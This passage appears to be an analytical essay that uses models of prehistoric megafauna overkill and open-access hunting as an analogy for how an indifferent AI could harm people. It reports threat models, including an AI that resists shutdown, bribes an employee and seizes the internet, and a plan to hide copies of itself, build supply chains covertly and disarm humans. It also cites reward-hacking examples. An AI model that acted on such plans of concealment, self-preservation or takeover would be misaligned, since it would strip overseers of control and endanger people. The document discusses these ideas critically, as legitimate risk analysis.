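Hunting is only one of several ways people endanger species today. In *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019) found that introduced species had contributed to about a third of animal extinctions since 1500 and a quarter of plant extinctions. In *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers*, Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues (2016) examined nearly 8,700 threatened or near-threatened species. Overexploitation affected 72% of them and farming 62%, and many species faced both. Overexploitation includes logging and fishing as well as hunting, and hunting affected only about a fifth of the species.

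Large animals are different because people deliberately kill members of nearly every threatened species. In *Are we eating the world's megafauna to extinction?*, Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2019) identified 362 living species of very large vertebrates, including fish. Of those with enough data, 59% were threatened. Harvesting for meat or body parts was a threat to 159 of the 162 threatened species with recorded threats. Most of these species face other dangers too, and a list of threats doesn't show which one would be decisive.

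These figures are evidence against Wentworth's guess that more than 99% of human-caused extinctions are side effects of changing the environment. The guess is wrong for megafauna. It could be closer to the truth for all species together, because most species are insects, plants and other small organisms, and many probably die out when a patch of forest is destroyed, before anyone has named them. Lists of known extinctions omit these species and so exaggerate the share due to hunting, but no count supports a figure as high as 99%.

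A weaker version of the guess, that hardly anybody wanted the species to disappear, holds up much better. It fits the moa, the sea cow and even the huia, a New Zealand songbird that *Scientists’ warning* lists among the victims of hunting for scientific collections. Collectors prized the bird, and each wanted a specimen.

### From islands to continents

Unlike mammoths, moa and sea cows had nowhere else to retreat to and no distant populations to replace those that hunters destroyed. The last sea cows lived around two small islands. Mammoths ranged across whole continents, so animals from one valley could repopulate the next after hunters had emptied it.

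Hunting can also wipe out a large population. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, may have numbered in the millions. *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* found that hunting alone could have wiped out two to six million birds within 350 years, even under assumptions that favoured survival. But auks were easier targets than mammoths because they had to come ashore to breed, which let hunters kill large numbers of them at a few colonies.

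Island and continental animals differed less in how familiar they were with people. Moa had never seen a human hunter, but neither had the ground sloths of South America or the giant marsupials of Australia.

Not every island lost its animals when people came. Godfrey and colleagues note that on Flores and Timor, which people reached during the last ice age, the timing of extinctions shows little connection to the first arrivals. The moa and the sea cow show that a few hundred or a few thousand people, wanting only food and fur, can wipe out a species within a lifetime or two. But they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they are famous for having died out this way.

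## How ordinary hunting can end a species

Mammoths ranged over far more land than moa, so hunters would have had to kill many more of them to wipe out the species. According to P3, ordinary motives became lethal because people had great power over their prey and nothing limited how much they took. A simple model shows how that could happen and roughly how much hunting it would take.

### Births and kills

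Ecologists often describe a population with the logistic growth equation. Let N be the number of animals, K the number that the land can support, and r the intrinsic growth rate, which is the yearly rate at which a population grows when it is small and food is plentiful. If people kill H animals a year, then

yearly change in N = rN(1 − N/K) − H

The first part is the herd's natural growth, meaning births minus natural deaths. In a small herd the bracket is close to 1, so the herd grows at nearly the full rate r. As N approaches K, food runs short and growth falls to zero.

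The herd adds the most animals each year when it is half the size the range can support, at N = K/2. Its growth is then r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4 animals a year. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest yearly kill that a population can replace indefinitely. If H is higher, kills exceed growth at any herd size, and the herd shrinks until no animals are left.

Suppose a region can support 100,000 large animals, and their maximum growth rate, r, is 0.03, or 3% a year. The maximum sustainable yield is 0.03 × 100,000 ÷ 4, or 750 animals a year. If 400 bands of 25 people live there and each band kills two animals a year, the total annual kill, H, is 800. That exceeds the sustainable yield by only 50 animals a year, but the species dies out in about 680 years.

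| Years after hunting begins | Animals left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 67,000 |
| 200 | 58,000 |
| 340 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 41,000 |
| 600 | 30,000 |
| 650 | 17,000 |
| about 680 | 0 |

The first generation would see the herd shrink by about 15% in 25 years, but then the decline slows. From about year 100 to year 500, the herd loses less than 5% per generation, which few people would notice without records. The decline becomes obvious again only in the last century.

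If the animals bred ten times as fast (r = 0.3), the limit would rise to 7,500 kills a year, and the same hunting would leave about 97% of the herd alive. This is why hunters can exterminate one species and barely affect another that they kill just as often.

The example's growth rate is fairly low. Modern elephants can increase by about 7% a year. At that rate, the limit would be 1,750, and each band would have to kill five animals a year instead of two to exceed it.

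The model also shows how hunting and a change in climate could combine. If the bands kill 740 animals a year from the slow-breeding herd, just under the limit, the herd settles at about 56,000 and could stay there indefinitely. But if a drought cuts it below about 44,000, natural growth drops to less than 740 a year, and the same hunting wipes the herd out. Without hunters, the herd would have recovered after the drought, so hunting would be a decisive cause in the sense of P1, even though the drought started the decline.

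### When prey becomes scarce

It is unrealistic to assume that hunters kill 800 animals a year however few remain, because scarce animals are harder to find. A better assumption is that kills fall along with the herd:

kills = qEN

Here E is hunting effort, such as the total days people spend hunting in a year, and q is efficiency, the share of the herd that one day's hunting kills. The herd stops shrinking when natural growth equals kills, which happens at N = K(1 − qE/r).

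Extinction is harder when kills fall as the herd shrinks. The 400 bands kill 800 of the 100,000 animals in a full herd each year, so qE, the share killed per year, is 0.008, or 0.8%. If they keep hunting equally hard, about 73,000 animals survive. The herd disappears only if qE stays above r, which here is 3% a year. That would take nearly four times as much hunting. If the bands killed 4% a year, the herd would be down to its last animal after about 1,000 years.

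People could keep hunting mammoths when few were left because they also ate many other things. If hunters can live on deer, fish or plants, E can stay high while the mammoths dwindle. An old objection to overkill, that hunters would have starved before they found the last mammoth, applies to predators that depend on one kind of prey. As that prey becomes scarce, the predator's numbers fall, E falls with them, and the prey can recover.

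### A herd that nobody owns

The economist Vernon Smith (1975), in *The primitive hunter culture, Pleistocene extinction, and the rise of agriculture*, argued that people kept hunting animals that were running out because no one owned them. Wild herds were an open-access resource, meaning anyone could hunt them and no one could reserve them for later.

In the invented example, a band that gave up hunting would reduce the yearly kill from 800 to 798. This would delay an extinction nearly seven centuries away by about 17 years, and only if no other band killed the animals it had spared. The band alone would lose the food from its hunts, while any benefit would go to everyone's descendants. Critch and Russell's "production web" of competing AI companies has a similar structure.

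Open access also leaves the hunters worse off. Suppose hunting stops being worth the trouble when fewer than 10,000 animals remain. Until then, each band has a reason to go out, so the herd falls to 10,000. A herd of that size grows by only 270 animals a year, so the bands can kill only that many each year without shrinking it further. A single owner would have a reason to stop much earlier, because keeping the herd at 50,000 would let the owner take 750 animals a year with little more than half the effort.

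Vernon Smith compared free-access hunting with the hunting that would be best for the whole society. He argued that mammoths, mastodons and camels were especially vulnerable because they were easy to hunt, valuable once killed, and slow to grow and mature. An animal that is easy to hunt and valuable is worth pursuing even when few are left. Free access also encouraged waste, which Smith thought was visible at some kill sites. Because hunters could kill animals freely, they lost nothing by taking the best cuts and leaving the rest.

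However, ownership does not fully protect slow-breeding animals. In this example, the mammoth herd grows by at most 3% a year. If hunting takes little effort and the owner would rather have 100 mammoths now than 103 next year, the owner gains by killing them all.

Prehistoric hunters may not have known the mammoths were running out, or may have known and not cared. Pacific Standard's *The Tragedy of the Woolly Mammoth* presents the extinction as a tragedy of the commons and argues that hunters could not have prevented it even if they had known and cared about the consequences. A third possibility, then, is that they did know and care, but had no assurance that anyone else would stop.

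### Why other food matters

If hunters exterminated the large animals and survived, they must have had something else to eat. Vernon Smith suggested that this food came from early farming or gathering. In *Megafauna extinction* (2006), Bulte, Horan and Shogren tested his suggestion with a model of North America and concluded that farming would probably have saved the animals.

In their model, households divide their time between hunting, growing or gathering plants, and making other goods such as clothes and tools. They choose what suits them this year without planning further ahead. The human population starts at 100 households, grows when food is plentiful and shrinks when people go hungry. The large animals form a single stock, which follows the logistic equation with a growth rate of 10% a year. Kills equal efficiency times effort times stock, as above.

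Bulte and colleagues measured animals in units of 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) of live weight and assumed that the continent could support 75 million units of megafauna.

| Food available | Households in the long run | Megafauna in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Megafauna only | 250,000 | 8 million units |
| Megafauna and plants | 310,000 | 7.25 million units |
| Megafauna, plants and small game | 1,050,000 | None after about 297 years |

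When megafauna are the only food, people multiply, overhunt, starve and recover several times before the numbers settle. Plant food supports a larger population, which should increase hunting, but it also gives people a better option than hunting when animals are scarce. The second effect nearly cancels the first.

Small game has the opposite effect because people hunt it in the same places as large animals. A hunter who is out after deer will still kill a mammoth if one appears. In the long run, the model's hunters kill about 30% of the small game each year, but the small game survives because its growth rate is 40%. The researchers assumed that large animals were equally easy to catch, so the megafauna also lose 30% a year but can replace only 10%. They died out within 294 to 408 years in every variation the researchers tried. To survive, they would have needed a growth rate above 31%,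 while the researchers give 7% for modern elephants and 16% for rhinos.

The same thing has happened without human hunters on Guam, where the invasive brown tree snake has wiped out many of the forest birds. The snakes also eat small lizards, which breed fast enough to keep the snakes numerous as the birds disappear. Bulte and colleagues also point to poachers in Africa who go out for elephants and shoot any rhino they meet, although hunting rhinos alone would not pay.

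The result depends on these chance encounters. If hunters could pursue small game without ever meeting a mammoth, for instance by hunting one by day and the other by night, they would stop hunting mammoths once they became scarce, and the mammoths would recover. Any overlap between the two kinds of hunting makes extinction possible again, though slower, and some overlap seems very likely. It is less clear that the other prey was small, because Potter's team found hardly any small mammals at Clovis sites. Larger animals that survived, such as bison and elk, may have fed the hunters instead, but they breed more slowly than hares, so they could not have supported such intense hunting.

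The finding that megafauna survive alongside farming is also weaker than it looks. The model combines all large species into one stock, which falls to about a tenth of its original size. A loss that severe could easily include the extinction of the slowest breeders. The model also omits land clearing by farmers, which seems to have mattered on Madagascar.

Vernon Smith also thought that the loss of the big animals led people to take up farming. Kumagai has since found evidence consistent with this. If Smith was right, farming was more a result of the extinctions than a cause.

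### Alroy's simulation of 41 species

The palaeontologist John Alroy avoided the problem of the single stock by modelling species separately. His 2001 simulation covered 41 large plant-eaters in North America, 30 of which are now extinct. It began 14,000 years ago with 100 people. In Alroy's preferred run, the human population grew by 1.66% a year at first and levelled off at around a million. He did not give the hunters a preference for large animals that would by itself explain the losses, and he left out climate change and the effects of each extinction on other species.

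The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species would survive, although it assumed little hunting, according to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*. Alroy concluded that the extinctions had been unavoidable and called overkill "a parable of resource exploitation". But guessing that all 41 species would die out would have given 30 correct answers. The simulation is therefore better evidence that light hunting could have caused losses on this scale than of why some species died and others survived.

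The losses took about 1,000 years. Alroy says in a press release from his university (Gallessich 2001, *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America*) that people "didn't realize it until it was too late". That is plausible for the early centuries, when most herds in the simulation stayed stable. But after about 500 years those herds fell steeply, and people alive then might well have noticed.

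In *Computer simulations of the extinction of megafauna*, Nielsen rejects such simulations altogether. He argues, among other things, that the simulated human population grows far too fast. It grows by 1.66% a year, doubling every 42 years, while he estimates that the world's population was then growing by less than 0.01% a year. But a world average is a poor guide to how fast a small group would grow on a continent with plenty of food and no other people. The objection still has some force, because nobody knows how fast the first Americans multiplied, and Stewart and colleagues found no link between human and animal numbers in the radiocarbon record.

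Steady population growth would explain another result that Nielsen finds suspicious, that the hunters have no visible effect for 500 years and then a sudden one. A hundred people increasing by 1.66% a year become about 14,000 after 300 years and about 375,000 after 500. The herds start to collapse once there are enough hunters to kill animals faster than they breed.

### How far to trust the models

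Nielsen is more convincing in arguing that a model is only a story until somebody compares it with data. The data are scarce, and nobody can measure how fast mastodon populations grew, so modellers have made very different assumptions. Bulte and colleagues assumed that megafauna populations could grow by 10% a year, whereas an earlier model by James Mosimann and Paul Martin used 25%. The choice matters a great deal because extinction depends on whether hunting exceeds this growth rate, r.

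Researchers have more evidence from islands. In *Small populations of Palaeolithic humans in Cyprus hunted endemic megafauna to extinction*, Bradshaw, Saltré and colleagues (2024) modelled a 500 kg dwarf elephant and a 130 kg dwarf hippo, which both vanished soon after people reached Cyprus about 14,000 years ago. The model combined fossil and archaeological data and suggested that hunters could have exterminated both species in less than 1,000 years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Could early humans have caused extinction of Cyprus dwarf hippos* (2024). This answers the claim that small groups of people could not have killed off the animals so quickly, but it doesn't show that hunting was the cause.

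South America is a harder case. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* supports a human cause, but it leaves open why the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama and probably the animal that people hunted most, survived while many species that people do not seem to have hunted died out. The guanaco's survival is easy to explain if it bred faster than ground sloths did. The extinction of the other species is more difficult to explain. People might have hunted them too lightly to leave many traces, as *New evidence of megafaunal bone damage indicates late colonization of Madagascar* suggests happened in Madagascar, but this explanation is hard to test because it would also fit a species that nobody hunted.

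Marchionatti raises another objection in *The economists and the primitive societies*, arguing that models in which people maximise their gains misrepresent hunter-gatherers and rest on doubtful assumptions. Bulte and colleagues concede part of this. The households in their model switch freely between hunting and farming, unconstrained by custom, and never limit how many children they have, although some foraging societies do. They also never make rules about hunting, which is the most important omission because a rule that people obeyed could prevent the extinction.

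### Do small societies conserve game?

Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, review the evidence and argue that a practice counts as conservation only if it prevents or reduces overuse and people designed it to do so. Many people cite respect for animals, knowledge of nature and rich wildlife as evidence that indigenous and other small-scale societies look after their environment, but these alone do not meet that definition. A band that kills few animals because it has few hunters is not conserving them, and it may kill more when it grows or finds a buyer for furs.

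Smith and Wishnie conclude that voluntary conservation is rare by this definition. It requires people to value future hunting enough to give up meat now, to notice that their prey is declining, and to get others to cooperate. Strong demand for the animals makes all of this harder. Sustainable use, however, is widespread. Some small-scale societies even increase the variety of wildlife, for example by burning or clearing small patches of land, which creates a mixture of habitats.

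Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How Much Is Enough*, compared two explanations of foraging using data from the Aché of eastern Paraguay and other groups. The evidence generally supported a model in which people choose how to forage according to what they get for their effort. It generally contradicted the idea that hunter-gatherers use resources sustainably because they need little and stop when they have enough.

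Gowdy (2021) objects that much of the unfavourable evidence mixes hunter-gatherers with small-scale farmers, and with marginalised peoples who hunt with modern weapons and trade with a dominant culture. The objection is fair. The Cree, for example, depleted their game while supplying European fur traders. But by the same reasoning, recent groups that manage their game well are no better a guide to the first Americans.

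Groups can overcome the problem of open access without a government. According to Pacific Standard, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that fishermen in Nova Scotia had developed informal rules against overfishing during the 19th and 20th centuries. Vernon Smith used his model to explain why later hunting societies developed conservation ethics and controls. The Nova Scotia fishermen had settled communities and could watch one another. The first people to spread across a new continent had neither advantage, and they could move to the next valley when game ran short. They were probably the people most likely to hunt without limits, since they also had no experience of a species dying out.

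### Where attitudes come in

The models are evidence that P3 overstates how large the capability gap has to be. To wipe out a herd, hunters need only kill slightly more animals each year than it can replace and be able to live without it. The tree snakes on Guam met both conditions with their bird prey without being cleverer than the birds in any way that mattered. A wider gap makes killing easier and so raises q, but a slow-breeding species can die out even when q is low if there are enough hunters.

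The equations have no term for how people feel about the animals, so feelings can affect the outcome only by changing how many animals people kill. Suppose that 20 of the 400 bands in the invented example revered the herd and never hunted it, while the others hunted as before. The yearly kill would drop to 760, still above the limit of 750, and the species would last about 1,700 years instead of 680. If 30 bands abstained, it would survive. Even if every hunter hated the animals, limiting each band to one kill a year would do better still, leaving about 84,000 of them.

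## How an indifferent AI could harm people

An AI's feelings toward people may matter as little to the danger it poses as hunters' feelings toward their prey do in the hunting models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that people are made of atoms it could use for something else (Yudkowsky, 2008).

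The remark comes from a passage about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could build things molecule by molecule and so rearrange all the matter in the solar system. It would rebuild its surroundings to suit its goal, without needing robot armies or blackmail. People would survive only if it chose its plans with their survival in mind.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a later version, in which Yudkowsky made the point in terms of opportunity cost. When an AI that wants only paperclips leaves a person alive, it gives up the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

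The remark is weak if taken literally, because all living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, about a tenth of the cement the world produces in a year. It is more convincing as a claim about land, energy and everything else that people need. But it doesn't explain why an AI would want more of these things than it already has.

### Different goals, same means

The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve itself, unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

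The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some things would help an agent achieve nearly any final goal. They include staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.
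3. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that these things are useful. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them, whatever their final goals.

Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an AI takes. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the AI would continue as long as no other use of the resources served its goal better.

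Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might not acquire more resources. If it lacks the technology to obtain or use them easily, the effort may not be worthwhile, and rivals of similar power may already have taken what is available. The argument is strongest for an AI with advanced technology and no serious rivals. These conditions resemble the large capability gap in P3. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions the danger to people, who might be threats to such an AI and who "certainly constitute physical resources".

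### From useful resources to lost ones

An AI could want resources without taking them from people, since there is plenty of matter and energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares used a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) to work out when an AI would take people's resources too.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions. An agent scores each region by how things end up there and chooses the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes that region's score. They prove that if exploiting such a region yields more resources than it uses up, and those resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan involves exploiting that region.

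The paper's simplest example represents each region as a row of digits. An agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent cares only about having as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts with ten 0s, while people live in another region with four digits. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn five of its own digits to change the other five, so it ends up with five 1s. If it also burns the people's four digits, it needs to burn only three of its own and ends up with seven 1s.

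Caring slightly about people would not necessarily protect them. If the agent added one point to its total for leaving their region untouched, it would score six for doing so, still less than the seven it would score otherwise.

In the model, the agent likewise trades with people only while it gains more from cooperation than it would from force. Other sources of energy don't protect people either, because the agent can use those and the people's region too. It would leave the region alone only if taking it used more resources than it yielded, so people's safety depends heavily on how little the agent would give up by sparing them.

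Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple. Its agent always finds the best possible plan, which no real system could do, and it stands outside the world it acts on. It also tries to get the highest score it can, however small the improvement. The theorem therefore shows what an indifferent agent of this kind would do, but not that anyone will build one.

### Does useful mean pursued?

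The main objection is that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may not destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about their people.

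Both examples involve agents that care about others, so they do not undermine the claim that an AI with no concern for people would have reason to take what people need. They do weaken P4, by making it less obvious that advanced AI would lack that concern.

Researchers who expect such AI often point to training that went wrong. One system was rewarded for leaving few tomato plants that looked dry, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained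 why this would be wrong.

The answer shows that the model recognised the moral problem, but it is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act while pursuing a goal of its own. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He was replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell argues that a machine could understand the trouble and disregard it, because its goal did not include what people were losing.

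Other critics question how much instrumental convergence can predict. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality only biases them towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a restatement of the thesis, accepts that unless we know how strong such a tendency is, we have "an incentive, not a prediction". *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one item on Bostrom's list, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its present goals. If so, an AI would have less reason to resist retraining, but it could still benefit from more resources.

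*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the thesis. It also assumes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals, and it finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most of them. But we often can't say which of two options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a large fortune and a large army let their owners do different things. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve whatever goal it had, so we would have much less need to know the goal.

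### The gorilla problem

Russell's comparison with gorillas requires fewer assumptions about an AI's goals. Gorillas now depend on what people decide to do with forests, guns and land, and they have no say in those decisions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

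This claim is about losing control, and extinction is only one possible result. Gorillas still exist, and many people work to protect them. If AI systems kept everyone healthy and entertained but made every important decision, people would be in the gorillas' position even though no one had died. In the 2019 article taken from the book, Russell writes that chimpanzees and other species "survive only because we deign to allow it". He thinks people who dismiss the risk have not explained why superintelligent AI would necessarily stay under human control.

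In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025; not the Nielsen who criticised the overkill simulations) summarises the common version of this argument: people ought to be wary of creating more capable successors, just as chimpanzees ought to be wary of people. As a human example of indifference, he cites colonial powers, which destroyed or oppressed indigenous peoples, often because those peoples were inconvenient and could not stop them. Many of these peoples suffered terribly but survived, so the example supports the fear of losing control better than it supports a prediction of extinction. For people to die out, an AI in control would also need to do something lethal.

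### Three routes to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers who criticised the comparison with extinctions, list three ways one species can wipe out another: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the climate or habitat. Threat models for AI include versions of these and a fourth, deliberately removing an obstacle. The table groups these four into three routes.

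| Route | What happened to other species | What an AI might do | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking what people live on | Hunters killed mammoths for food, leaving less prey for other predators | Take farmland, energy and raw materials, or even human bodies | Instrumental if it uses people's bodies, otherwise usually a side effect |
| Altering the environment | Construction and foreign species changed the Hawaiian chaff flower's islands | Poison the land, heat the planet or change the air | Side effect |
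| Removing obstacles | Governments paid bounties for dead wolves | Disable or kill people who could shut it down | Instrumental |

An AI would resemble a mammoth hunter most closely if it used people as material. Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which an AI that runs a social media service tries to avoid being shut down. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more general AI, then asks the stolen AI to take over the internet. A war follows, and the survivors live pleasantly under AI rule. The AI systems then secretly build an economy that doesn't need people, and harvest all living things, including humans, as fuel and building material for new machines.

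It is easier to see why an AI would want people's land and energy than why it would want people themselves. In that case, people would be more like the sabre-toothed cats than the mammoths. Paul Martin thought the cats starved because hunters killed their prey. The hunters wanted meat, and a cat's death gave them only a little less competition.

**Altering the environment.** Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI that is told to cure cancer and covers the land with robotic laboratories, destroying the living world. Wentworth's AI, which removes the oxygen from the air to prevent rust, is another example. The farmers who cleared woodland on Madagascar still needed fertile soil and clean water, but machines need neither, so an AI could ruin both without harming itself.

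Richards and colleagues point out that this kind of extinction doesn't require intelligence. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. The researchers use this example to argue that superior intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. But it also shows that one form of life can destroy many others without having any aims. Plants had millions of years to do this, whereas an AI would have to do the damage before people could stop it, or be too powerful to stop.

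**Removing obstacles.** In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would have two reasons to act against people. People could switch it off, and they could build a rival superintelligence that it would have to share resources with. The risk of a rival might make it act early, since it could not control when one would appear.

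The supplement describes a plan that an AI could follow. It avoids arousing suspicion and hides copies of itself where nobody will look. It hires people who don't know about each other to do small, harmless-looking tasks, until it has its own factories and supply chains. Finally, it takes away people's ability to interfere. Until then it has a reason to hide what it is doing, so this route is very different from the chaff flower's extinction.

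In the last step, the AI might only need to disarm people rather than kill them, just as eliminating the malaria parasite would make it unnecessary to wipe out mosquitoes. This route also depends on people being able to threaten the AI, so a very wide capability gap would weaken the reason to remove them, even though it would make the other two routes easier.

Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that none of the three ways on their list applied to AI at the time. They expected a superintelligence to protect people because people supply AI with its electricity, chips and networks, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. They acknowledged that this could change if everything from mining to chip-making ran without human workers. The protection therefore lasts only while AI depends on people, and companies have commercial reasons to automate whatever they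 can.

### Starvation through industrial growth

Critch and Tsimerman also describe how automation could kill everyone without any person or machine having that goal. They call this unintentional omnicide, omnicide being the killing of all or almost all people. Their story begins in 2026 and ends soon after 2030:

1. Businesses hand their correspondence to language models, which are cleverer and more patient than human staff.
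2. Humanoid robots become cheap and common. Professionals need them to keep up with their work, and many people come to see them as friends.
3. Campaigners argue that robots are sentient. Some countries give them legal rights, and eventually let them hold office.
4. Robots join the workforce as legal persons and take over almost all paid work. They become the main producers and consumers, and a majority of voters.
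5. In more and more regions, solar panels and other equipment for machines earn more than crops, so they replace farmland. Pollution that is toxic only to living things increases.
6. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power. Machines kill violent protesters "as pests", and within a few years most of the remaining people starve.

Some of this killing is intentional, since the machines kill the protesters to get them out of the way. Critch and Tsimerman still class the outcome as unintentional because most people die from the loss of farming, which nobody chose as a way of killing them.

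The farmland in step 5 works much like a herd under open access. A landowner who replaces crops with solar panels keeps all the extra profit but removes only a tiny part of the world's food. One who refuses loses money and barely delays the famine, like a band that spares two mammoths a year.

Scarcity should normally slow this down. As food ran short, its price would rise until farming paid better than solar power again, just as hunting becomes less rewarding when prey is scarce. But this works only if hungry people can pay the higher price. So the scenario requires people to lose nearly all their income and wealth, as well as the power to vote themselves a share of what the machines produce.

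Richards and colleagues had already objected to scenarios of this kind, arguing that the path to a fully automated economy would be long and that each major step would give people a natural chance to intervene. Critch and Tsimerman's story suggests why people might not take those chances. The early steps bring better service, cheap help and economic growth, and the harm becomes obvious only once people are a powerless minority. The objection is still reasonable for steps 3 and 4, because legislatures would have to give machines property and political rights. If they refused, human owners would keep the profits and could still buy food, but everyone else might depend on the owners' generosity or on taxes.

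### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar end without robots that vote. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. AI could weaken this dependence in several ways at once:

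1. **Work.** Companies replace staff with AI that is cheaper, faster and easy to copy, and competitors have to follow. Wages fall, so people have less to spend and businesses have less reason to make what they want.
2. **Government.** States begin to live on taxes from AI profits instead of wages. They may then become less answerable to their citizens, as some states that live on oil revenue already are. Automated police and armies also remove an old safeguard, because human soldiers can refuse orders.
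3. **Culture.** An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology no longer needs living people to keep it going.
4. **Lost remedies.** Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A government could support the unemployed with money from AI profits, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

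Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AIs obedient would not solve the problem, because it could arise even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains they depend on stop being profitable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread job losses to people who cannot afford to survive, and classes it as unintentional harm that no single agent causes.

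Here the shared resource is society's need for people, which companies deplete when they replace workers with AI. Each company keeps the savings, while everyone loses bargaining power. But restraint is harder for companies than it was for the hunters. A band that spared mammoths lost some meat but could live on other food, whereas a company that keeps its human staff may go bankrupt and lose its customers to rivals. So although a small minority of bands could save the hypothetical herd by sparing mammoths, the same share of companies might achieve nothing by keeping their staff.

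Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the kinds of feedback that make things worse and treat people almost as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it cope with the disruption, and that China's government can exert tighter control over how companies use AI. A uniform worldwide loss of human power therefore seems unlikely.

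This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but it is less clear that resistance would stop it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. A strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' labour, so resistance would have to succeed before AI had replaced most human labour. Differences between countries would help only if the cautious ones could keep up economically and militarily with the rest. Jedlička also thinks the most serious disruption could come from conflict over AI, which could begin before the technology is capable of taking over.

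## Whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone

All of these routes require an AI, or an economy run by AIs, to do something lethal. A common objection is that an indifferent AI would have no reason to, since it could get nearly all the energy and materials it wanted from the rest of the solar system.

### Why plenty elsewhere would not protect people

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, answers the objection in four steps:

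1. Living things hold usable energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.
2. The Sun holds far more. If an AI surrounded it with solar collectors, or took it apart, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.
3. The AI could take both, as the agent does in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, provided the biosphere yields more energy than it costs to collect.
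4. People might build a rival superintelligence, and killing them would be easier than guarding against that.

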